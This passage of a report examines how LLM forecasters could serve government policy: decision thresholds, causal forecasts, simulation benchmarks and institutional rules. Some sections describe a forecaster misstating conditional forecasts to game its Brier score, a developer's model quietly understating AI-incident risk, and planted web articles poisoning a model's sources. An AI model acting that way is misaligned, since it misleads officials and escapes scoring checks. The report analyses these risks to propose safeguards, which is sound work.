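Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched public sample, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The description made almost no difference in the public sample.

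Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but timing could too, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. Kahn and colleagues say their design can't prove that training caused the difference in caution.

Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, so relying too little on advice is also a danger. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

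These results apply only partly to governments. Cadets could check the AI's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes, but an official has no such guide for checking a forecast that a ceasefire has a 30% chance, which should make it harder to find good reasons to reject a bad forecast. Officials may also have classified information and years of regional experience that the lay participants lacked, so their edits could improve a model's forecast where a volunteer's would not. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning working analysts to forecast with or without a current system and comparing both groups' scores with those of the system alone.

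## What a forecast must provide to guide a policy decision

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't tell an official what to do. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to reinforce the power grid against a cyberattack. Its case for acting might go like this:

1. If the ministry does nothing, there is a 15% chance of a successful attack.
2. The attack would cause a loss of 100 (in millions of pounds, say).
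3. Reinforcing the grid costs 10 and prevents the loss.
4. Paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 15 is worthwhile, so the ministry should act.

An ordinary forecast is relevant only to the first premise. It usually gives the overall chance of an attack, which may differ from the chance if the ministry does nothing.

### Acting above a threshold

If the second and third premises hold, the ministry should act whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose a model gives 4% when the true chance is 15%. The ministry does nothing and faces an expected loss of 15, while acting would have cost 10, so the error raises its expected loss by 5. The same error worsens the model's expected Brier score on that question by only (0.04 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.012.

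Averaging over many questions makes such errors harder to see. Suppose the ministry faces 100 decisions with the same costs and consults one of two models.

| | Forecast for 10 events with a true chance of 15% | Forecast for 90 events with a true chance of 50% | Average Brier penalty for errors | Expected cost of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 50% | 0.001 | 50 |
| Model B | 15% | 60% | 0.009 | 0 |

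Model A would rank higher on a leaderboard, but Model B leads to the right decision every time.

A forecasting error changes a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the forecast and the true chance. If the ministry's threshold were 3% or 30%, it would lose nothing by relying on the 4% forecast. Averaged over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, the loss from the error is about 0.6, compared with 5 at the ministry's actual threshold. The Brier score is an average of this kind. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that it gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even for someone who uses only one of them.

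The effect also appears in tests of language models. *Probability Contracts* (2026) compares averaging two of a model's probabilities for the same event with picking one of them at random. Averaging never gives a worse expected Brier score, but it led to costlier decisions in 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost.

An official can instead score a system at the threshold for acting. For each past question, the system gets 10 penalty points if its forecast was above 10%, 100 if its forecast was lower and the event happened, and none otherwise. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) does something similar for weather forecasts, comparing the loss a decision-maker would expect from each forecast with the loss that followed. Such a score needs a long record, because a single missed attack counts as much as ten unnecessary precautions.

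The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If reinforcing the grid would stop only half of the attacks, spending 10 prevents an expected loss of 50 per attack, so the threshold rises to 20%. With a 15% chance of an attack, doing nothing would then be the right choice.

### What happens if we act

Officials have historically made little use of forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. One reason they give is that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would differ if investment were higher or lower.

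A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. Metaculus asks for these forecasts in pairs, one assuming the condition occurs and one assuming it doesn't. But the difference between the two forecasts is not necessarily the effect of the condition. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad. The forecast can be accurate even if the election result has no effect on the economy.

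The same problem arises in AI policy. Suppose a government might require licences for advanced AI models, and the chance of a serious incident depends on how dangerous new models look.

| Evidence about new models | Chance of this evidence | Chance that licensing passes | Chance of an incident without licensing | Chance of an incident with licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
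| Reassuring | 70% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |

Suppose licensing cuts the risk of an incident by a quarter whether or not the evidence is alarming, but legislators mostly pass it when the evidence is alarming. The correct conditional forecasts might then be 24% if licensing passes and 15% if it doesn't. An official who read that gap as the effect of the policy would conclude that licensing raises the risk by nine points. The causal forecast, which estimates what licensing itself would change, is 14% with licensing and 19% without. If an incident would cost 100 units, licensing is worth adopting if it costs less than about 5.

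The resolution criteria can also be misleading. Licensed companies may have to report incidents they would otherwise have kept quiet, so the number of reported incidents could rise while the actual number falls.

Forecasters can get closer to a causal forecast by comparing cases with the same background. In the table, comparing only the alarming cases shows the true effect, a fall from 40% to 30%. Forecasters rarely know which background facts matter, so they would have to consider many. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, too many to ask people about, but researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI system could handle them. He says at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

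Comparing cases that match on a list of facts fails to isolate a policy's effect if the list omits a fact that influences both the policy and the outcome. It also fails if the list includes a consequence of the policy. For example, if licensing prevents incidents by making companies withdraw risky models, comparing only cases with the same number of withdrawals would hide the benefit.

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to its commercial forecaster, recommends one tool for conditions outside the user's control and a separate causal tool for choices the user can make. A condition can matter even when the two conditional forecasts are nearly identical, although the guide treats such forecasts as a sign that the condition doesn't matter. If licensing had cut the risk by somewhat more than a quarter in the example above, the two forecasts would have been equal even though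 the policy worked well.

### Testing causal forecasts in a simulated world

Once a law has passed, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the concept. The institute does not appear to have published the results. Its researchers thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, but expected gradual improvement.

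The institute has since turned to computer simulations, which can be replayed. IARPA's FOCUS programme proposed a similar approach in 2017, in which people would forecast the course of AI-played games of *Civilization*, a strategy game about building empires. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60. The researchers then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as switching a country's government to a republic, and let the game continue. Because they made the change themselves, it could not have resulted from how the country was already doing.

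In this first version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 without a change and 0.360 when the researchers switched the government. The second score is worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. An empty condition left its score almost unchanged, so the phrasing alone does not explain the difference. Lee, Merrill and Karger describe these tests as demonstrations rather than a full benchmark.

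The expanded version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), replays each game 1,000 times from turn 60. The share of replays in which an event happens is a good estimate of its true probability, so the researchers can score a forecast by its distance from that estimate. They asked 24 models for forecasts, then revealed one fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked again.

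When a fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often changed them too much or too little, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The new forecasts were typically off by about 34 points. A simple baseline, the average rate of the same kind of event in the other games, was off by about 25 points and beat every model.

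This result probably understates what current AI systems can do. The baseline had information from other games that the models lacked, and the researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting. Also, most of the error came from the models' original forecasts, since someone who knew the true starting probability and ignored the new fact would have been off by only about 12 points.

The Freeciv part of the new version covers only conditional forecasts. The researchers tested causal forecasts with Starsim, a disease model, by asking how many people would catch an infection if 25%, 50% or 90% of a population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better. The models' errors were about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%.

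Models have presumably read far more about how vaccines slow an epidemic than about how a new licensing law changes the behaviour of AI companies, so the vaccine result is weak evidence about policy forecasts. Freeciv's computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, unlike real governments. Alexander defends the method by arguing that the simulations need only show how much worse a system does as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal, and that this gap may be similar in the real world, though nobody has tested whether it is.

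### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In the extreme case, where the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50% and an outbreak happens only if it doesn't act, no single probability can be right.

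A warning that leads a government to prevent an attack can score as a bad forecast. Suppose a system gives each of ten border attacks a 70% chance, which is correct if the borders are left unprepared. The government reinforces all ten borders, which cuts the chance to 20%, and two attacks happen. The system's Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. A second system, whose forecasts nobody acted on, gives each attack a 20% chance and scores 0.16. If the government had trusted the second system and left the borders unprepared, about seven attacks would have happened.

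If developers retrain the first system on these outcomes, it could learn that warning signs are usually followed by peace. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which predictions change the data used to train later versions of a model.

A low forecast can be self-defeating too. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and no chance if it acts. If forecasters think the government is 80% likely to act, they should forecast 8%. An official who acts only on forecasts above 10% would then do nothing, and the risk would be 40%.

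Some forecasts help cause the events they predict. A published forecast of war might lead a government to mobilise, and its neighbour could see that as a threat. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice over five rounds and saw an AI's prediction of what they would choose. The AI's method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to the predictions. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores might conclude that the AI had improved.

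Sarma and colleagues see the same risk in forecasts of AI progress, since optimistic ones attract money and talent. They cite as a precedent Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. In the border example, the forecaster can give a 70% chance of attack if the government does nothing and 20% if it reinforces the border, and both numbers remain correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the event only through the action named in the forecast. If publishing the forecast also makes the attacker change its plans, both numbers may be wrong.

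Conditional forecasts are also hard to score because an official's choice determines which forecast gets tested. Suppose one peace plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If a forecaster reports these figures honestly, the official picks the first plan, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first plan 20%, the official picks the second, which halves the chance of peace. The forecast for the second plan is accurate and the false 20% is never tested, so the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

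This behaviour can arise without any intent to deceive, if developers train a system to improve its Brier score on decisions that its own forecasts influence. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well the official's decision turns out, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. That is harder in government, where a policy's results may take years to appear and officials may disagree about what counts as success.

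### Long horizons and questions that never resolve

A forecast of what will happen if a policy passes can be scored only if the policy passes. If licensing has a 25% chance of passing in each case, a researcher needs about 400 questions to get 100 forecasts that can be scored. Those 100 would also come mostly from alarming situations, so they would provide little evidence about licensing in calmer ones.

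Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have no track record, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over to them. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about when AI would reach this kind of milestone, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before.

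Weak forecasts are more tempting to use when the possible loss is very large. If an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 and a precaution costs 10, the ministry should act above a probability of 0.001%. No forecasting record is long enough to distinguish 0.001% from 0.1%, so in practice the decision depends on the size of the loss. Sarma and colleagues note that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. They add that a poorly designed rule can also do harm that is easy to overlook because nobody can count it, such as preventing research.

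One alternative is to forecast an earlier event that would change the long-term estimate. In a case study of AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called conditional trees, in which experts link short-term questions to a long-term one. Suppose experts estimate a 10% chance of a serious harm over 20 years and a 20% chance that models will fail a certain safety test next year. If the models fail, the estimate of harm rises to 30%, and if they pass, it falls to 5%. An official who should act when the chance of harm is above 20% can wait for the test result and prepare a response in the meantime. The result will help score the 20% forecast of failure, but the 30% and 5% estimates will remain expert judgments.

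Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for policy responses in advance, such as AI systems becoming able to complete software projects that take several weeks. They also caution against automatic responses. AI systems have already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them.

### Decisions that forecasts can already inform

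Forecasts are easiest to use when a mistake does little harm and the official makes the same kind of decision many times. In monitoring, for example, a system can update forecasts on hundreds of topics every day, and an analyst can start with the topics whose forecasts have changed suddenly. A false alarm wastes an hour of the analyst's time. The system doesn't have to predict the effects of any policy, and reading an article rarely changes the event being forecast.

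Triage, or deciding which cases to look at first, depends more on discrimination than on calibration. A system whose probabilities are all too high can therefore still help a foreign ministry decide which embassies should review their evacuation plans, as long as it ranks the riskier countries higher.

Budgeting is harder because it depends on amounts. If a health ministry sets its budget at the 75th percentile of a forecast, it should run short a quarter of the time. Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in US states, using historical data. Twenty weeks ahead, actual cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time. A more capable model may not help. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may suddenly change course. A ministry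 could correct for such errors if it had a record of how similar forecasts turned out.

The best case for wider use is that forecasts can be far from perfect and still improve many small decisions. Suppose a ministry faces 100 risks with the same costs as the grid decision. It knows that half have a 5% chance and half a 20% chance, but not which are which. Without a forecast, it treats each risk as having a 12.5% chance, so it acts on all of them and pays 1,000. A forecaster who sorted every risk correctly would cut the expected total to 750, because the ministry would act only on the likelier half. A forecaster who put a fifth of the risks in the wrong group would still cut it to 900. Forecasts would lower the expected total as long as fewer than a third of the risks were in the wrong group.

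AI forecasts are also cheap enough for decisions of this size. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, and all three may share the same mistakes. But a human team would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, so in most cases the realistic alternative is an official's own guess, which usually has no track record either.

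Harford also worries that powerful companies will control the systems that make forecasts, an objection that better accuracy would not answer. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the surest way to predict where people will be is to control where they go. A company that sells forecasts to governments may also want to avoid regulation. If it gave a 4% chance of an AI incident when its own best estimate was 15%, and answered 499 other questions honestly, the false forecast would worsen its expected average Brier score by about 0.00002. No leaderboard would detect so small a change, yet the forecast could persuade a ministry not to act.

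## Use by governments, and rules that would make it safer

Governments have far more experience with forecasts from crowds of people than with forecasts from language models. US intelligence opened its first crowd platform in 2010, and the British government followed in 2020. Most of the American platforms closed, having had little effect on what policymakers read, and the reasons apply to LLM forecasters too.

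### Crowd platforms in Washington and London

The first US platform was a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, where staff traded in points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that it collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One person they interviewed estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports. Samotin and colleagues say the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, though David Mandel argued in a 2019 commentary that it was too soon to tell.

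No agency became the market's permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which sits at the centre of the US intelligence agencies, took it over and then returned it to IARPA, a research agency. Funding ran out in 2020. The forecasting methods from IARPA's 2011 to 2015 tournament had even less influence. Agencies circulated the training material, but none of the interviewees knew of an attempt to use the methods in a finished report.

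A later platform, open to the public, began as CSET's Foretell, became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022, and passed to RAND in 2024. INFER's stated purpose was to support policymakers in the intelligence agencies and the Defense and State departments. In May 2025, RAND (2025) wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND has since shut it down and left an archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) described the forecasts as "a unique source of information" for US officials, but neither INFER nor RAND appears to have published a case in which a forecast changed a decision.

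Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, has fared better. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), its users include civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, and its questions range from an invasion of Taiwan to Arctic sea ice. It had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments after a year and about 2,000 by February 2023. That month, INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would compare forecasts on the same questions about science and technology. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which sets standards for the UK's intelligence analysts, lists crowd forecasting among its projects.

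*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) presents Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the US, citing mainly the number and variety of people who take part. Cosmic Bazaar has succeeded at recruiting forecasters, but the British government does not appear to have published the platform's accuracy or its effect on decisions.

### Why officials passed over the forecasts

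Samotin and colleagues asked 25 people with experience in US national security how a forecasting programme could become permanent, and grouped their answers by the obstacle each implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers can't act on a probability |
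| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials don't know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time for a new tool |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

The researchers recruited most interviewees through their own contacts, and the percentages measure opinions about causes. But the gap between the top three rows and the bottom two is large.

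One interviewee argued that few high-stakes choices depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. The difference doesn't affect a decision when the threshold for acting lies outside that range, and forecasters can learn the threshold only by asking officials. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* says that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over questions that mattered to policy. It proposes that officials help write the questions and that agencies later review how the forecasts affected decisions.

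An LLM forecaster saves analysts' time, but only 8% of interviewees raised time as an issue. It doesn't provide the missing responsible office or give analysts a reason to use it. It does provide a written explanation, which crowd forecasts often lacked, and officials told Ciocca and colleagues that they wanted to see the evidence behind a number. Officials may therefore accept forecasts from models more readily than forecasts from crowds, even though such explanations are a weak guide to accuracy.

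### LLM forecasters in government

No government, intelligence agency or international organisation appears to have published a scored trial of an LLM forecaster, or a decision that relied on an LLM forecast. Secret trials may well exist. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies use advanced AI almost entirely in secret.

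Public sources show more government interest in AI forecasting than use of it. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, examined how analysts should present AI-enriched intelligence to senior officials. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (March 2026) reported on plans at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies. Companies are selling to this market. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) reports that in late October the US firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, an AI tool that uses local data to estimate the risk of conflict and protests in a country, though the launch does not show that any government relies on the tool.

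The closest thing to AI in policy forecasting is a method from RAND and Metaculus, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman. It breaks scenarios into drivers and early signals, then turns the signals into questions that people forecast. Metaculus's AI generated the example map of questions. Using a model to propose questions is a safer start than using it to answer them, because an official can immediately see whether a question is relevant.

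The best-documented case of officials relying too much on an AI system involved identifying a ship's cargo, not forecasting. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). US forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Officials cannot check a forecast such as a 30% chance of war before acting on it in the way they could check the ship's cargo.

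### Rules that already apply

The main US rule on expressing likelihood is ODNI's *ICD 203*, an intelligence community directive first issued in 2007. Analysts must choose their words for likelihood from a fixed scale. A Federation of American Scientists list from July 2026 still shows the 2015 revision as current.

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
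| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who turned a model's forecasts into these words would lose information needed for decisions. A ministry that should reinforce its power grid when the chance of an attack is above 10% can't tell from "very unlikely" whether to act, because the term covers everything from 5% to 20%. The scale also doesn't define the event being forecast. According to The Washington Times (2026), the 2026 US threat assessment judged that China "probably" would set the conditions this year for annexing Taiwan "short of conflict". "Probably" means 55% to 80%, but nobody can score the judgment without a rule for what counts as setting the conditions.

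Most of the officials Ciocca and colleagues asked wanted likelihoods given as percentages, and one suggested rounding to the nearest 5. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a history on the CIA's website.

Other parts of the directive suit LLM forecasters well. Analysts should state what causes their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and which indicators would change it. A model can draft both, though a person would have to check them. However, the directive doesn't require agencies to keep numerical scores. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told a National Academies meeting that without such scores, agencies won't be able to judge whether new analytic tools are useful.

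ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* governs AI that US intelligence agencies build, buy or use. It requires each agency head to name a chief AI officer, while bias in analysis falls under ICD 203. Federal law also requires the director of national intelligence to keep policies on the governance, documentation and auditing of AI. A separate standard covers how analysts should cite AI-generated material, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines*. If the citation stays in as a report moves up the chain, readers can see that the claim came from a chatbot.

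The main rules for civilian agencies are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and keep a person in control. National security systems are exempt, which excludes most geopolitical forecasting. The definition also leaves a gap, because an official who reads a forecast alongside other papers can say it was not a principal basis for the decision, even if the official just adopted the forecast's number.

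None of these rules was written for forecasts that many offices buy from a few companies, and that arrangement creates risks of its own.

### The same error in many offices

Suppose a minister thinks a neighbouring country has a 50% chance of a coup, and any one office is three times as likely to warn of a coup if one is coming as if it isn't. Three independent warnings would raise the chance to 96%, but if all three offices consulted the same model, their warnings count as only one, and the chance is 75%. Sharing a model also makes it less reassuring when no office gives a warning. If five offices each miss 20% of coups independently, all five will miss the same coup only about once in 3,000 coups. If they share a model, they will all miss the same 20%.

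Using several models helps less than it seems to. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r* and no shared bias, averaging their forecasts reduces the Brier score to a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* of its original value. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, so averaging them leaves 85% of the score. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of people in earlier research, averaging three forecasters leaves 47%. Part of the 0.77 arises because all three models are scored against the same outcome, so the avoidable error would fall by more than 15%. Even so, a second or third model is a poor substitute for an independent view.

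An agency can get an independent view from people who write down their forecasts before they see the model's. Eight people who each spend half an hour on 100 questions a quarter would need 1,600 hours a year, about one full-time post. The agency could cut this by two-thirds if, like Metaculus, it gave each person a random third of the questions. The forecasters must also work without the shared model, or the agency will pay for forecasts that repeat the model's.

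In Samotin and colleagues' interviews, 60% of interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Some of the others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. The same rule for a single LLM forecaster would be worse, because every analyst would get the same number and agreeing with it would be the easiest option. Requiring analysts to log their own forecast before seeing the model's, and then explain any large gap, would keep the useful part of the rule.

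### False material where a model will search

One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees wanted assurance that nobody had tampered with the information behind a forecast. A classified platform makes tampering harder. An LLM forecaster that reads the open web is more exposed, because a hostile government can influence it just by publishing something the model will find. In an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, a small model adopted the claim in a single misleading article on 81% of questions. Larger models may be harder to fool, and there appears to be no public case of anyone distorting a government's forecast in this way.

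Showing the base rate beside the forecast makes such distortion easier to notice. If coups happen in 5% of comparable countries each year and the model forecasts 30%, its evidence must have multiplied the odds by about eight. An official who sees both numbers can ask which source justifies the increase. The same check works for a forecast far below the base rate, which an attacker planning a surprise would want.

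The agency can also remove each source in turn and rerun the forecast to see how much the result depends on it. At the $8 that Alexander paid for one forecast, testing 30 sources would cost about $240, which is too much to spend on every question but reasonable for one that might trigger an evacuation. An attacker can defeat the test by placing the same claim on several sites, so analysts need to group articles by where the claim first appeared. Limiting searches to approved sources is simpler, but it would exclude the obscure local documents that give the best systems some of their advantage. The agency should also save every page the model reads, because a planted page may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

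### Models that forecast their makers' regulation

A company that understated the risk of an AI incident on one question would barely change its average score, so its forecasts on AI policy need a separate record. Suppose a developer's model gives a 4% chance to events whose true chance is 15%. A checker who objects when five or more of 50 such events happen would catch the error about 89% of the time, and would wrongly object to accurate 4% forecasts about 5% of the time. At 18 AI-policy questions a year, collecting 50 would take nearly three years. The check would also miss a company that skewed only the few forecasts that mattered most to it.

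Nobody appears to have shown that a commercial forecaster is biased toward the AI industry, but such a bias could arise without intent, for example from training text that repeats the industry's arguments. Buying a second forecast from a rival company doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since the same laws would apply to both. A government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the best of these are less capable than the best closed models and need skilled staff. For questions about AI law, human forecasts are probably worth their cost, provided the forecasters don't work for AI companies.

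### A number without its record

A forecast of 12% doesn't show whether the system has made a thousand such forecasts or none. Anyone quoting the number should therefore include the system's track record each time. A hypothetical entry for a coup forecast might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 12% within a year (separate runs gave 7% to 19%) |
| Base rate in comparable countries | 3% a year |
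| Analysts' forecast, made first | 6% |
| Past coup forecasts of 10% to 15% by this system | 40, of which 3 came true (7.5%) |
| Range of true rates that fits this record | About 2% to 20% |
| Threshold for moving embassy staff | 10% |

The 12% forecast is above the threshold, but the record is also consistent with a true rate well below it. The spread of the runs shows only how much the model's forecasts vary from run to run, so an official should not treat it as the range in which the true probability lies.

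The main drawback is the time it takes to build a track record. To know within about 10 percentage points how often a system's 30% forecasts come true, an agency needs about 80 resolved forecasts near 30%. The RAND archive and its predecessors scored 298 questions over seven seasons. Spread evenly over ten probability bands, that is about 30 per band, and fewer if topics such as coups and chip exports are scored separately. A programme that closes after a few years won't have enough resolved forecasts to justify keeping it.

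A forecasting record describes only the model version that made the forecasts, so it may not apply to a newer one. Agencies can check by running the old and new versions side by side for some months, though this doubles the computing bill. Some staff will resist keeping any record. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that mid-level bureaucrats would be apprehensive about scores that showed where they had been wrong.

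### Who answers for the decision

As another interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." US law requires a named person or office to answer for analytic standards, and each agency has a chief AI officer, but neither role covers individual decisions based on forecasts. A named official could sign for each such decision and record the threshold for acting, the reason for the choice, and their own estimate, written down before they see the model's. In an emergency this record could be a few lines, though a ship's captain may not have time to write even those.

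Accountability can also make officials timid. If an accurate forecast puts the chance of an attack at 15%, an official who pays for a precaution will seem to have wasted money in 85% of cases, because no attack would have come anyway. An official who ignores the forecast will look sensible in those cases. Auditors who judge single outcomes will therefore usually reward the second official. They can avoid this by reviewing the whole log of decisions, including bad choices that turned out well.
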